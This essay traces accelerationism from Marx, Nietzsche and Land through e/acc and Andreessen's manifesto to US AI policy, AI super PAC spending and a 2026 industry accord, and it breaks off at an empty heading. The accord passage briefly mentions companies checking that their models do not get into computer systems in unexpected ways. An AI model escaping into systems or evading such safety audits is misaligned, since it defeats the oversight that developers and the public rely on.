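# Accelerationism in Technology Culture: Its View of Introspection, Speed and Deliberation

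## What is accelerationism, and where did it come from?

Accelerationists believe that people should speed up technological and social change instead of restraining it. The name dates from 2010, when the British critical theorist Benjamin Noys applied it to an attitude towards capitalism that he disliked, but the writers who later adopted it trace the idea back to the 1840s. Beyond wanting faster change, accelerationists agree on little. Left accelerationists want to speed technology up in order to move beyond capitalism, while right accelerationists want to drive capitalism further. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began online in 2022, wants companies to develop artificial intelligence (AI) as fast as possible. Many of its supporters are techno-optimists, who believe that technology is the main source of human welfare and that more of it is nearly always better. Noys (2025)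 notes in *The Corpse of Accelerationism* that violent far-right groups use the same word for a different doctrine, which calls for attacks that hasten racial conflict and destabilise the existing order.

The newer accelerationists write mostly about AI, and their disputes with opponents depend on a few terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence is an AI system that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

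### Introspection, deliberation and delay

Technology-minded accelerationists oppose introspection by individuals, deliberation by groups and the delay of technologies, often all together. Introspection is examining one's own motives, feelings and past conduct. Deliberation is weighing reasons and alternatives before acting. Individuals can deliberate too, but accelerationists mostly object to deliberation by regulators, boards and the public. Delay is postponing the development or release of a technology for any reason.

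Introspection, deliberation and slowness can easily occur separately. A founder who never asks why her last company failed may still spend a year testing a product before she sells it. A parliament may debate a technology for ten years while firms go on selling it. A shortage of chips can delay a release without anyone reflecting on it. So a good argument against one of these habits does not refute the others. For example, if brooding makes people unhappy, it does not follow that drug trials are too long.

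Accelerationists have not attacked delay, deliberation and introspection equally hard. The best-known recent statement of their outlook is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023). Andreessen is plainest about delay, naming "deceleration" as an enemy. On deliberation, he attacks "vetocracy", meaning rule by whoever can block a decision, and the Precautionary Principle, roughly the rule that a new technology should wait until there is good evidence of its safety. He is much less clear about introspection. He rejects guilt, resentment and "victim mentality", but these are states of mind, not methods of self-examination. He also recommends "deliberately and systematically transforming ourselves" into people who can advance technology, which would seem to require some introspection. His first epigraph, from the novelist Walker Percy, complains that man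 "has not the faintest idea of who he is".

### Marx, Nietzsche and Marinetti

Writers chose accelerationism's ancestors in retrospect, and they did not all choose the same ones. Robin Mackay and Armen Avanessian's anthology *#Accelerate: The Accelerationist Reader* (2014) starts with Karl Marx's notes on machines and Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). Noys's book gives more space to the artistic avant-gardes of the early twentieth century. *A Marxist heresy?*, a review of both books in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, makes this comparison.

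Marx gave the clearest early version of the argument in a speech in Brussels on 9 January 1848, *On the Question of Free Trade*. Britain had just repealed the Corn Laws, its duties on imported grain, and the manufacturers who campaigned for repeal had told their workers that the duties were a tax on wages. Marx spends nearly the whole speech attacking these manufacturers. He has the workers reply that the duty cost each of them about three pence a week, while a hand-loom weaver's weekly wage fell from 28 shillings in 1815 to 5 in 1843. At twelve pence to the shilling, the weaver lost 276 pence a week, about 92 times the duty. Marx adds that Manchester had 1,088 cotton spinners at work in 1829 and 448 in 1841, though the smaller number tended some 53,000 more spindles.

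Then, in the last few lines, he votes for free trade, because it "hastens the social revolution". He argues that free trade removes the last barriers to the growth of capital. As capital grows, it concentrates in fewer hands, ruins small owners, replaces skilled workers with machines and makes crises more frequent. He expects the conflict between workers and owners to sharpen until it ends in revolution. He thinks protective duties lead to the same result more slowly, since they build up large industries that come to depend on the world market anyway.

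Accelerationists inherited this pattern of pushing on with a process they consider destructive because of what lies at the end of it. The argument depends entirely on sharper conflict leading to revolution. If no revolution follows, the weavers have starved for nothing, and the speech offers no evidence that one will follow beyond the general theory behind it.

Friedrich Nietzsche made a similar argument from the opposite political side, in an unpublished note of autumn 1887. His sister and his friend Peter Gast later printed it as number 898 of *The Will to Power*, and *The strong of the future* (Obsolete Capitalism, 2015) reprints it in several languages. In Walter Kaufmann's English version, Nietzsche calls the "homogenizing of European man" a great process that nobody can obstruct, and writes that "one should even hasten it". He did not admire the result. He thought modern society was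 making people more alike and weaker in will, and that this levelled population could justify its existence only by serving "a higher sovereign species" that would stand on top of it.

Nietzsche does not mention Marx in the note, but his argument has the same form, since both welcome the acceleration of something they deplore. Marx wanted the process to end class divisions, while Nietzsche wanted a gulf between ranks. The preprint *Who are "The strong of the future"?* counts this fragment and Marx's notes on machines as the two pillars of accelerationism, and it criticizes accelerationists for seldom interpreting the fragment in any depth. Their neglect is understandable, given that the passage favors a gulf between ranks.

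The Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti celebrated speed without saying where it should lead. *The Futurist Manifesto*, which he published in 1909, declares speed a new kind of beauty and prefers a racing car to the *Victory of Samothrace*, a celebrated Greek statue. It complains that literature has so far praised "pensive immobility", and asks what use there is in looking back. The opening story expresses contempt for deliberation. Marinetti is racing his car when two cyclists wobble into his path, "like two persuasive but contradictory reasons". He stops short, pitches into a ditch full of factory mud and climbs out overjoyed. He had no theory of history to justify his taste for destruction. He wanted to glorify war, demolish museums and libraries, and fight morality and feminism, and he expected younger men to throw the Futurists into the waste-paper basket when the Futurists reached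 forty.

### Paris and Warwick

Accelerationism takes its slogan from *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. They were writing after the student and worker revolt of May 1968, and many on the French left had lost patience with parties and state planning. Deleuze and Guattari ask whether the revolutionary path is to withdraw from the world market, as the economist Samir Amin had advised poor countries to do. They wonder whether to go further into "the movement of the market" instead, and to "accelerate the process", a phrase they attribute to Nietzsche.

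Deleuze and Guattari used "the process" to mean what they called deterritorialization, the loosening of people, goods and customs from the fixed places a society has given them. The British philosopher Nick Land, who did the most to revive the passage, explains the idea through machines. A thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature by correcting every departure from it, whereas a deterritorializing process carries a system ever further from where it began. Deleuze and Guattari took the picture of capitalism dissolving old orders from Marx and the verb "accelerate" from Nietzsche, but they dropped Marx's organised working class and Nietzsche's ruling species.

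Whether Deleuze and Guattari quoted Nietzsche fairly is disputed. Pasquinelli (2014), in *Code Surplus Value and the Augmented Intellect*, calls the line a misquotation. The verb is accurate, however. Nietzsche wrote *beschleunigen*, which the French translator Pierre Klossowski rendered as "accelerate" in 1969, and Obsolete Capitalism argues that this is closer to the German than Kaufmann's "hasten". But Nietzsche wanted to accelerate the levelling of Europeans, while Deleuze and Guattari applied the verb to the dissolving force of the market. Their passage is also more tentative than its reputation suggests. It consists largely of questions, and the claim that capitalism has not yet dissolved enough is qualified with a "perhaps".

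Jean-François Lyotard, a French philosopher of the same generation, dropped the tentativeness. He wrote in 1972 that capitalism would not perish of "bad conscience" but "through excess". In *Libidinal Economy* (1974) he claimed that the English workers of the nineteenth century had "enjoyed the hysterical, masochistic, whatever exhaustion it was" of industrial labour, and had also enjoyed losing their villages and their old identities. Marx had described the same dissolution, but his starving weaver was injured by it. Lyotard left out the injury, and with it the most obvious reason a worker would have for wanting a revolution. *Effective Accelerationism*, a post on the writer Mattie Colquhoun's blog Xenogothic, offers a more charitable reading. In this reading, Lyotard still hated capitalism but recognised that it had produced the people who hated it, so no critic could stand outside it.

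*A Marxist heresy?* identifies the problem with this French phase. Marx could call the speed of capitalism progressive only because he viewed it from the standpoint of a future without capitalism. Without that future, only novelty for its own sake remains, and consumer markets already supply that. People living through such a time may feel that things change constantly without moving forward.

Land accepted the loss of that future and eventually turned it into a doctrine. In the 1990s he was the leading figure in the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), a group of staff and students at the University of Warwick who mixed French philosophy with science fiction and electronic dance music. Sobchak, writing in *The Spectator*, calls its members "ostensibly Marxists" and says that many have since moved right. In their early texts, they still promised that a technological offensive would slip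 out of capitalism's control. Noys called the result "Deleuzian Thatcherism".

Land added a mechanism, positive feedback, in which a process's output strengthens its own cause, so that the process speeds up until something stops it. *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (Land, 2017) describes commerce and industry as two halves of such a circuit. Trade pays for machines, machines produce more to trade, and each round runs faster than the last, leaving less time to decide anything. In Land's view, the circuit has no purpose beyond its own growth, and "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master". *The Ecstasy of Acceleration* (Tuomas, 2022) traces how Land came to see capital itself as an artificial intelligence alien to humanity. By then Land had given up hope of anything after capitalism. In Land's account, destroying capitalism and intensifying it are the same thing.

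Admirers of Deleuze and Guattari have objected that this is not what they meant. Velcro City's *Them’s the brakes* quotes the theorist Andrew Culp, who says Land's early work abuses them more than it uses them, because it sets humans against machines and they recognised no such opposition. Deleuze and Guattari also held that capitalism keeps rebuilding some of the boundaries it tears down. When Lê raised this point in *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, Land replied that he did not care what they had wanted and that they had "Absolutely zero authority" for him.

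### A name, and a left-wing claim to it

The word accelerationism appeared in Roger Zelazny's science-fiction novel *Lord of Light* in 1967. Noys first used it in print in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010), as a criticism. By his definition, which e-flux's *Escape Velocities* reproduces, accelerationists believe that capitalism generates the forces that will dissolve it, so radicals should make capitalism more extreme, on the principle of "the worse the better". He had Deleuze and Guattari, Lyotard and the sociologist Jean Baudrillard in mind.

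People who adopted the label soon objected that this was a caricature. Mark Fisher, a cultural critic who had belonged to the CCRU, wrote that accelerationism "does not mean accelerating any or everything in capitalism willy-nilly". He argued for accelerating only what capitalism sets in motion and then has to obstruct, such as desires it stirs up but cannot satisfy. This view is more defensible than the one Noys attacked, because it abandons collapse as a strategy and requires accelerationists to say which processes are worth accelerating.

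Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek set out a left-wing version of accelerationism in their *Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013). They kept Land's enthusiasm for technology and for cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, but took their politics from Marx. The French writers had drawn on the *Communist Manifesto*, in which capitalism melts everything solid. Williams and Srnicek drew instead on Marx's argument of 1859 that social arrangements that once helped production eventually become "fetters" on it. If capitalism now holds technology back, a left-wing government could release it. They wrote that the infrastructure of the present economy does not need to be destroyed, but "needs to be repurposed towards common ends." They dropped the earlier frenzy, hope of collapse and indifference to human purposes, and returned to reason and planning.

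The manifesto drew criticism from both sides. *A Marxist heresy?* argues that its key term had quietly become "repurposing", which means steering technology rather than speeding it up. A left that wants public control over technology may need to slow some parts down, and then it is unclear why the word "acceleration" applies. Land rejected the project altogether, arguing that a left-wing version is impossible because anything capable of feeding social acceleration is by its very essence capital. This settles the question by definition. If a state raised output quickly without private owners, Land would have to call that state capital too, and those who disagreed with him would learn nothing from the label.

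In 2017 Land remarked that left accelerationism had turned back into ordinary socialism, and his critics have largely not contradicted him. Looking back in November 2025, Noys found that few left-wing accelerationists remained and that those who did were more sober than before. He thinks the surviving versions of accelerationism are on the right.

### The founding of e/acc

In May 2022 a Twitter user called Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder, began a post with the words "Introducing effective accelerationism". A newsletter from the same month, by Jezos and three other pseudonymous writers (@bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle), is the earliest known statement of the ideas behind the movement, often shortened to e/acc. Jezos has conceded that the first announcement was partly a joke, according to *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic essay on the movement in The New Atlantis.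 The founders drew on physics, holding that the universe favours forms of life that use ever more energy, but most people who put "e/acc" after their names online seem to have understood it as a simpler call to build things and stop apologising for it.

The movement was easier to define by the groups it opposed. Its name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find the ways of doing the most good. Many effective altruists regard advanced AI as an existential risk. The accelerationist movement's other main opponent was AI safety, the field that studies such dangers. Accelerationists called people in both groups "decels", short for decelerationists, or "doomers".

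Two public statements about AI risk in 2023 gave e/acc's supporters something to oppose. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. Over a thousand people signed at the outset, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. In May leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's DeepMind signed a one-sentence warning about the risk of extinction from AI. The New Atlantis finds this historically odd, because programmers in the 1990s had fought for the right to publish their code, whereas these engineers were asking for restrictions on their own work before anybody could point to the harm. E/acc's supporters saw these appeals as a loss of nerve and replied that people learn about a new technology by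 using it.

Some accelerationists did not dismiss the dangers of AI. Bayeslord wrote that the founders considered work on alignment valuable, as a kind of "reliability engineering", and that they wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". This narrows the disagreement, since people who want safe AI and people who want fast AI can both fund alignment research. They still disagree about whether anyone should have to wait for its results.

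In December 2023 *Forbes* identified Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian theoretical physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, as the person behind the Beff Jezos account. The National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver compared recordings of Verdon and Jezos and confirmed that the voices matched. *Forbes* defended the disclosure as in the public interest. The next day Verdon posted a photograph of himself under his own name, and later that month he appeared on Lex Fridman's podcast, where Fridman introduced him as the movement's creator.

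### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Andreessen co-founded the browser company Netscape and later the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. He published his manifesto on the firm's website on 16 October 2023. It is long and consists mostly of one- and two-sentence paragraphs, many of which begin "We believe".

Andreessen argues that everything good comes from economic growth, and that societies that stop growing turn on themselves and decay. He says growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. He concludes that only technology can drive growth for ever, because populations in rich countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited. He thinks markets are the best way to organise technology because the relevant knowledge is scattered among buyers and sellers, and no central planner can gather it. He takes this point from the economist Friedrich Hayek.

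Marc Andreessen uses Nick Land's term "techno-capital machine" for the combination of technology and markets. He defines accelerationism as the "conscious and deliberate propulsion" of technological development. He wants to put intelligence and energy, which power the machine, in a positive feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity". He would raise everyone to the energy consumption of the rich countries, then multiply consumption there by a thousand, then do the same for everyone else. He believes that the Earth could hold 50 billion people, that AI is a universal problem solver, and that slowing it down will cause preventable deaths.

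Parts of this rest on respectable economics. Andreessen cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators capture about 2 per cent of the value they create, with the rest going to society. He concludes that innovation is philanthropic "by a 50:1 ratio". But philanthropy implies intent, and these benefits arise whether or not anyone intends them. The estimate is also an average over past inventions, some of which could have done great harm. Andreessen gives weaker support for his claim that technology can solve every material problem. He lists hunger, darkness, cold, heat, isolation and pandemics, and names an invention that dealt with each, but these examples don't show that every other material problem can be solved.

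Andreessen writes under the heading "The Enemy" that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He says a "mass demoralization campaign" has worked against technology and life for six decades under names including "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He also lists stagnation, socialism and central planning, bureaucracy, monopolies and cartels, censorship, and experts in an "ivory tower" who never face consequences for their mistakes. This groups together people as different as someone who calculates the odds of a reactor accident and someone who wants the economy to shrink, who have little in common except that both might object to one of his projects. He explains their arguments as symptoms of *ressentiment*, the term Nietzsche used for a bitterness that becomes a morality, rather than answering them separately.

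Andreessen quotes Nietzsche at length on the Last Man, a comfortable creature who takes no risks and wants what everyone else wants. This is the levelled European of the 1887 note, in which Nietzsche proposed to speed up the levelling. Andreessen instead declares it the enemy. He is not quite consistent, since a few pages earlier he approvingly quotes Andy Warhol on the beauty of an economy in which the president and the bum on the corner drink the same Coke.

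Andreessen's borrowing from Marinetti is short and nearly verbatim. He introduces it as a paraphrase of "a manifesto of a different time and place" and does not name the author, though Marinetti is on the reading list at the end. The three sentences that follow come from the seventh point of the *Futurist Manifesto*, which is about beauty, struggle and the need for every masterpiece to be aggressive. The only change of substance is that Marinetti wanted poetry to be "a violent assault on the forces of the unknown", and Andreessen replaces poetry with technology. He leaves out the war, the burning libraries and the contempt for women, and elsewhere he professes Enlightenment values and free inquiry. It would be unfair to read Futurist politics into three sentences. Still, he could have praised invention by borrowing from many gentler authors, and he chose one who was drawn to force.

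Andreessen also denies that his philosophy is political or utopian. *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023) disputes both points. On politics, the text supports Meyer, because it names socialism and "statism" as enemies. Andreessen has a stronger case on utopia, since he speaks of taking people as they are and improving things at the margin, but he also expects the price of most physical goods to fall close to zero. His firm returned to the manifesto on 1 January 2026, when it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), the podcast episode in which the two founders discuss it.

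### The dispute over descent

On the blog Xenogothic, Colquhoun disputes that e/acc belongs to the line of thought that runs from Marx to Land, calling it "nothing more than a rebranding of neoliberalist market optimism". On this account, every earlier version of accelerationism wanted to get past the present order or at least expected to see it torn apart, and e/acc has dropped that aim entirely. The best evidence is a reply by Garry Tan, the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, to a video that had linked e/acc to the older doctrines. Tan described himself as a moderate Democrat and said that technological optimism was at the core of e/acc. Acid Horizon's podcast episode *Effective Accelerationism* is similarly scornful of Andreessen, but it is not independent support, since Colquhoun was a guest on it. Colquhoun also still identifies as an accelerationist, and so has an interest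 in defending the older tradition.

Land has expressed support for e/acc, and The Spectator reports that he has an almost mythic standing in Silicon Valley. Noys, a critic of accelerationism, says that e/acc borrows from Land and from science fiction.

The writer Émile Torres instead traces e/acc to two older Silicon Valley subcultures, transhumanism and extropianism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. Extropians, an especially optimistic branch of transhumanism, prized progress and resisted attempts to restrain it. Torres also points out that e/acc shares more with effective altruism than e/acc's supporters like to admit, including a concern with the very distant future and the spread of intelligent life through space.

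Andreessen's reading list allows a rough test, at least for his version. Of its 56 entries, three (Nietzsche, Marinetti and Land) come from the lineage described above. Marx, Deleuze, Guattari, Lyotard, Fisher, Williams and Srnicek are missing. About a third of the names are economists, most of them friendly to free markets. The list also includes Beff Jezos, Bayeslord and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who predicts that humans will merge with their machines. A reading list shows whom an author wants to claim as influences, not whom he has learned from, but this one fits the contents of the manifesto well. The manifesto makes Hayek's and Milton Friedman's case for markets, and a reader could follow nearly all of the text without having heard of Land.

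The exception is the feedback loop between technology and markets, which Andreessen credits to Land by name. Land sees humanity as the temporary host of a process that serves nobody, but Andreessen writes of the same machine that "It serves us." This disagreement matters more than the shared idea, because who benefits determines whether people have any reason to want the acceleration. "Market optimism under a borrowed name" is therefore a fair description of the manifesto, although the manifesto borrows this one idea as well as the name. The description fits Verdon's e/acc less well. His ideas about energy, cosmic expansion and minds that may not be human have little to do with Hayek, and Torres's genealogy explains more of them.

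Land's approval does not settle whether these ideas descend from his, since an author can welcome followers who have misread him. He could hardly complain about being misread, because he said he did not care what Deleuze and Guattari wanted. Critics who quote Land's bleakest passages against Andreessen are attacking a view that Andreessen explicitly rejects. They would do better to ask Andreessen why a process that feeds on its own growth should go on serving the people it passes through. Land answered that question, but Andreessen leaves it open in his manifesto.

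## How much has accelerationism shaped companies and governments?

Many American companies and officials have acted as accelerationists would want since 2023, but this alone does not show that accelerationists influenced them. An investor can put "e/acc" after his name and keep investing as he did before. A government can scrap rules on AI because it fears China or dislikes regulation in general. Showing that the doctrine shaped a decision would require some evidence that the people who made it held the doctrine and would otherwise have decided differently. Many people have adopted the label and many decisions fit the doctrine, but very few decisions have been traced to it.

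Even those who adopted accelerationist ideas may owe little to the movement. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* describes Andreessen's manifesto as formally stating a view that technology executives and Twitter users already held. Andreessen had held a similar view since before e/acc existed. Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, points to his 2011 and 2020 essays praising software and building things. The movement gave him a name for his views and some allies, but he would probably have opposed AI regulation without it.

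### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The nonprofit board had a duty to humanity, not to shareholders, but it controlled a company that had taken billions of dollars from investors. Several early reports attributed the dismissal to worries about the dangers of AI.

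Andreessen angrily took the same view. He posted "E/acc!" on the Saturday and reposted a thread that began with Matt Parlmer, the head of a manufacturing company, telling "doomer people" that they had wasted their one shot. The Beff Jezos account advised making sure that a company's board was friendly to e/acc and not to effective altruism. David Sacks, an investor and ally of Elon Musk, wanted Altman reinstated, the board replaced by "founders and investors who have skin in the game", and the nonprofit turned into an ordinary corporation. Lichtenberg collected these posts that weekend, before anyone outside knew the board's reasons.

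Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Later evidence gives only limited support to the view that his removal was a fight between accelerationists and doomers. In March 2024, a review by the law firm WilmerHale attributed the removal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI commissioned the review, so it is not a neutral source. Helen Toner, one of the departed directors, said in May 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, among other things. In her account, safety was one of the subjects on which the board could not trust him, and she did not describe a vote on how fast AI should go.

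Accelerationist opinion does not seem to have brought Altman back either. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Many of the employees also held shares whose value depended on the company surviving. Those pressures would have worked just as well without any accelerationist posts. Part of what Sacks asked for happened in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, though the nonprofit kept formal control. The need to raise capital is enough to explain that change.

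The crisis did change how people talked. Many began to sort everyone in AI into two camps, and investors now had a vivid story about how cautious directors might put their money at risk.

### Washington in 2025

Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and three days later signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". It revoked several of the Biden administration's directives. On 23 July the White House published an AI Action Plan with three further orders, which Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* summarises. One speeds up the construction of data centres, which house the computers that AI runs on. Another promotes exports of American AI. The third requires federal agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and "ideological neutrality".

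The first part of the plan is titled "Accelerate AI Innovation", but some of the plan's details fit accelerationism less well. An order on ideological neutrality places a new condition on what companies can sell to the government, and a state programme to promote exports is industrial policy, which is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's attack on central planning. Much of the rest already had support from both parties, so the influence of a small online movement isn't needed to explain it. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) noted that the plan aligns with many of the 89 recommendations in an earlier congressional report that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, helped to lead, including those on computing power for researchers, AI education in schools, and better evaluation of AI systems.

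The best evidence that accelerationism influenced government is that people close to the movement had access to the White House. Sacks, who had wanted investors to run OpenAI's board, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. According to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, the White House released the plan at a summit co-hosted by *All-In*, the podcast that Sacks presents with three other investors. But Sacks also had investments, a party affiliation and views on competition with China, and nobody has shown which of these motivated him. Dean Ball, a policy analyst on the White House staff, did most of the drafting of the plan.

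Accelerationists had more trouble with the states, which had passed most of the country's AI rules while Congress passed very few. The industry wanted one set of national rules that would override state law. In 2025 House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Trump then tried to get around Congress with an order on 11 December that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

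The White House tried again with a legislative framework in 2026. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, describes it as proposing to preempt state laws and create no new regulatory bodies. Congress had not enacted it by July. In August, Jenkins (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, reported that Trump was still pressing for federal preemption of what he called "cumbersome" state laws. Accelerationist donors wanted preemption more than any other policy, but a president friendly to them could not get it through Congress.

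### Campaign money and the 2026 midterms

The donors tried to change Congress instead, using super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reported that Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with $100 million and aimed to defeat candidates who favoured stricter rules. A rival network, Public First, followed a few months later. The figures below come from *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) and the public radio station WYSU (2026).

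| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Known backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, $1 million; Anthropic, $20 million in February 2026 to a linked nonprofit, on condition that it does not go to elections |
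| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Bores was a New York state assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. In June 2026 he ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on him at $21.3 million, slightly below the sum of the figures in the table. That was about 42 per cent of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries. Bores lost, although his side had spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future, which opposed him. The winner, Micah Lasher, also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety.

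Elsewhere its record looked excellent. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates it had backed had won their primaries and only one had lost, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. But a high win rate means little if a committee mostly backs likely winners. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake network, which the AI committees took as their model. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

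The AI committees gained little from their spending in the November elections. They had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle. Leading the Future spent about $10 million of this on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and had just over $20 million left. The competitive race in which the industry spent the most was for the Senate in South Carolina, where it backed Darline Graham, a Republican. Stan puts the spending on her at $4.8 million, while *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts it at nearly $4.1 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". A conservative AI group, Alliance for a Better Future, spent about $2 million supporting Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas, and all four lost.

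This is hard to interpret because Democrats won control of Congress, and most Republicans whom either AI network supported in close races lost, including Public First's. Those candidates may have lost for any number of reasons. Most of the often-repeated $250 million total is also cryptocurrency money, including $64 million spent on a single Senate race in Ohio. Public First's side had one clear success in Colorado, where Manny Rutinel unseated a Republican congressman whom it had spent $600,000 opposing.

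The committees' behaviour is a better indication. Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. They had fought openly in the primaries but mostly stayed out of the races that would decide who controlled Congress. Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Accelerationist donors used a large budget to make AI regulation a national issue, but they did not get a Congress that shared their view.

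### The laboratories ask to slow down

The companies that build the most advanced AI had meanwhile begun to ask for restraint. In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested in a blog post that the world might benefit from slower development, provided that its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. In July, senior employees of several laboratories signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a worldwide effort to slow automated AI development. If these employees are right, the laboratories had been moving fast largely because their rivals were, and a company in that position will accelerate regardless of what its staff believe.

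In August, Sacks was still arguing against a new regulatory agency, which he called "a DMV for AI" (Fortune, 2026), after the state offices where American drivers queue for their licences. He predicted that models would face long waits for testing and approval, and that the rules would put the US at a disadvantage to China, which would not adopt them.

Then, on 12 September, Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had just left the industry, accusing the two companies of "gambling with our lives". *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) describes the three steps Amodei proposed. AI companies would let outside evaluators work on site. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would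 then try to bring authoritarian ones into a global effort. Amodei wrote that progress would "still seem fast".

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all said that day that they agreed, but Trump did not. According to the Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, he complained that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy".

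Six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that subscribers would get less for their money. Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

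The plaintiffs are not accelerationists, but a win for them would help accelerationists. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) notes that they accept a company slowing down on its own, and companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. They object only to rivals deciding the pace together. Their lead lawyer warned that AI "could kill us all" if private companies control its safety by agreement among themselves. Their case is weakest on whether the companies made an agreement, which American antitrust law generally requires. Executives who publicly praise the same essay on the same day may simply have the same opinion. But Amodei did propose limits on progress that bind several companies, and the plaintiffs would have a much better case if the companies carried out his second step without a waiver. OpenAI has paused some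 of its training runs in 2026, which a company may do by itself.

### The Accord

On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, whose AI business includes Musk's xAI. The accord's name comes from an order of the same day, in which Trump told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, internal audits, external audits and supervision by company boards. It adds that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments legally binding. Vice President JD Vance preferred to present them as an alternative to regulation, according to Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

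Officials and the six companies set deadlines at a meeting on 3 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It must also announce by then how it will check that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance by that date.

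Trump's AI policy is a poor fit for 404 Media's headline that technology companies backed him for acceleration and got a "decel" president. He revoked the previous government's directives, pushed to get data centres built faster and kept fighting state laws. None of the Accord's milestones requires a company to delay a model or limit its capabilities. A company could hire its auditor and still release models faster than before. An accelerationist who values alignment work, as Bayeslord does, could sign the Accord without much discomfort. It would become a real restraint if auditors could stop a release, or if the government made the commitments binding.

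Since 2025, the government has therefore changed less than it appears to have, and the companies have changed more. Trump accepted some oversight that he had shown no interest in before, while the heads of four leading laboratories publicly endorsed the idea that e/acc was founded to oppose.

### Whose interests does each side serve?

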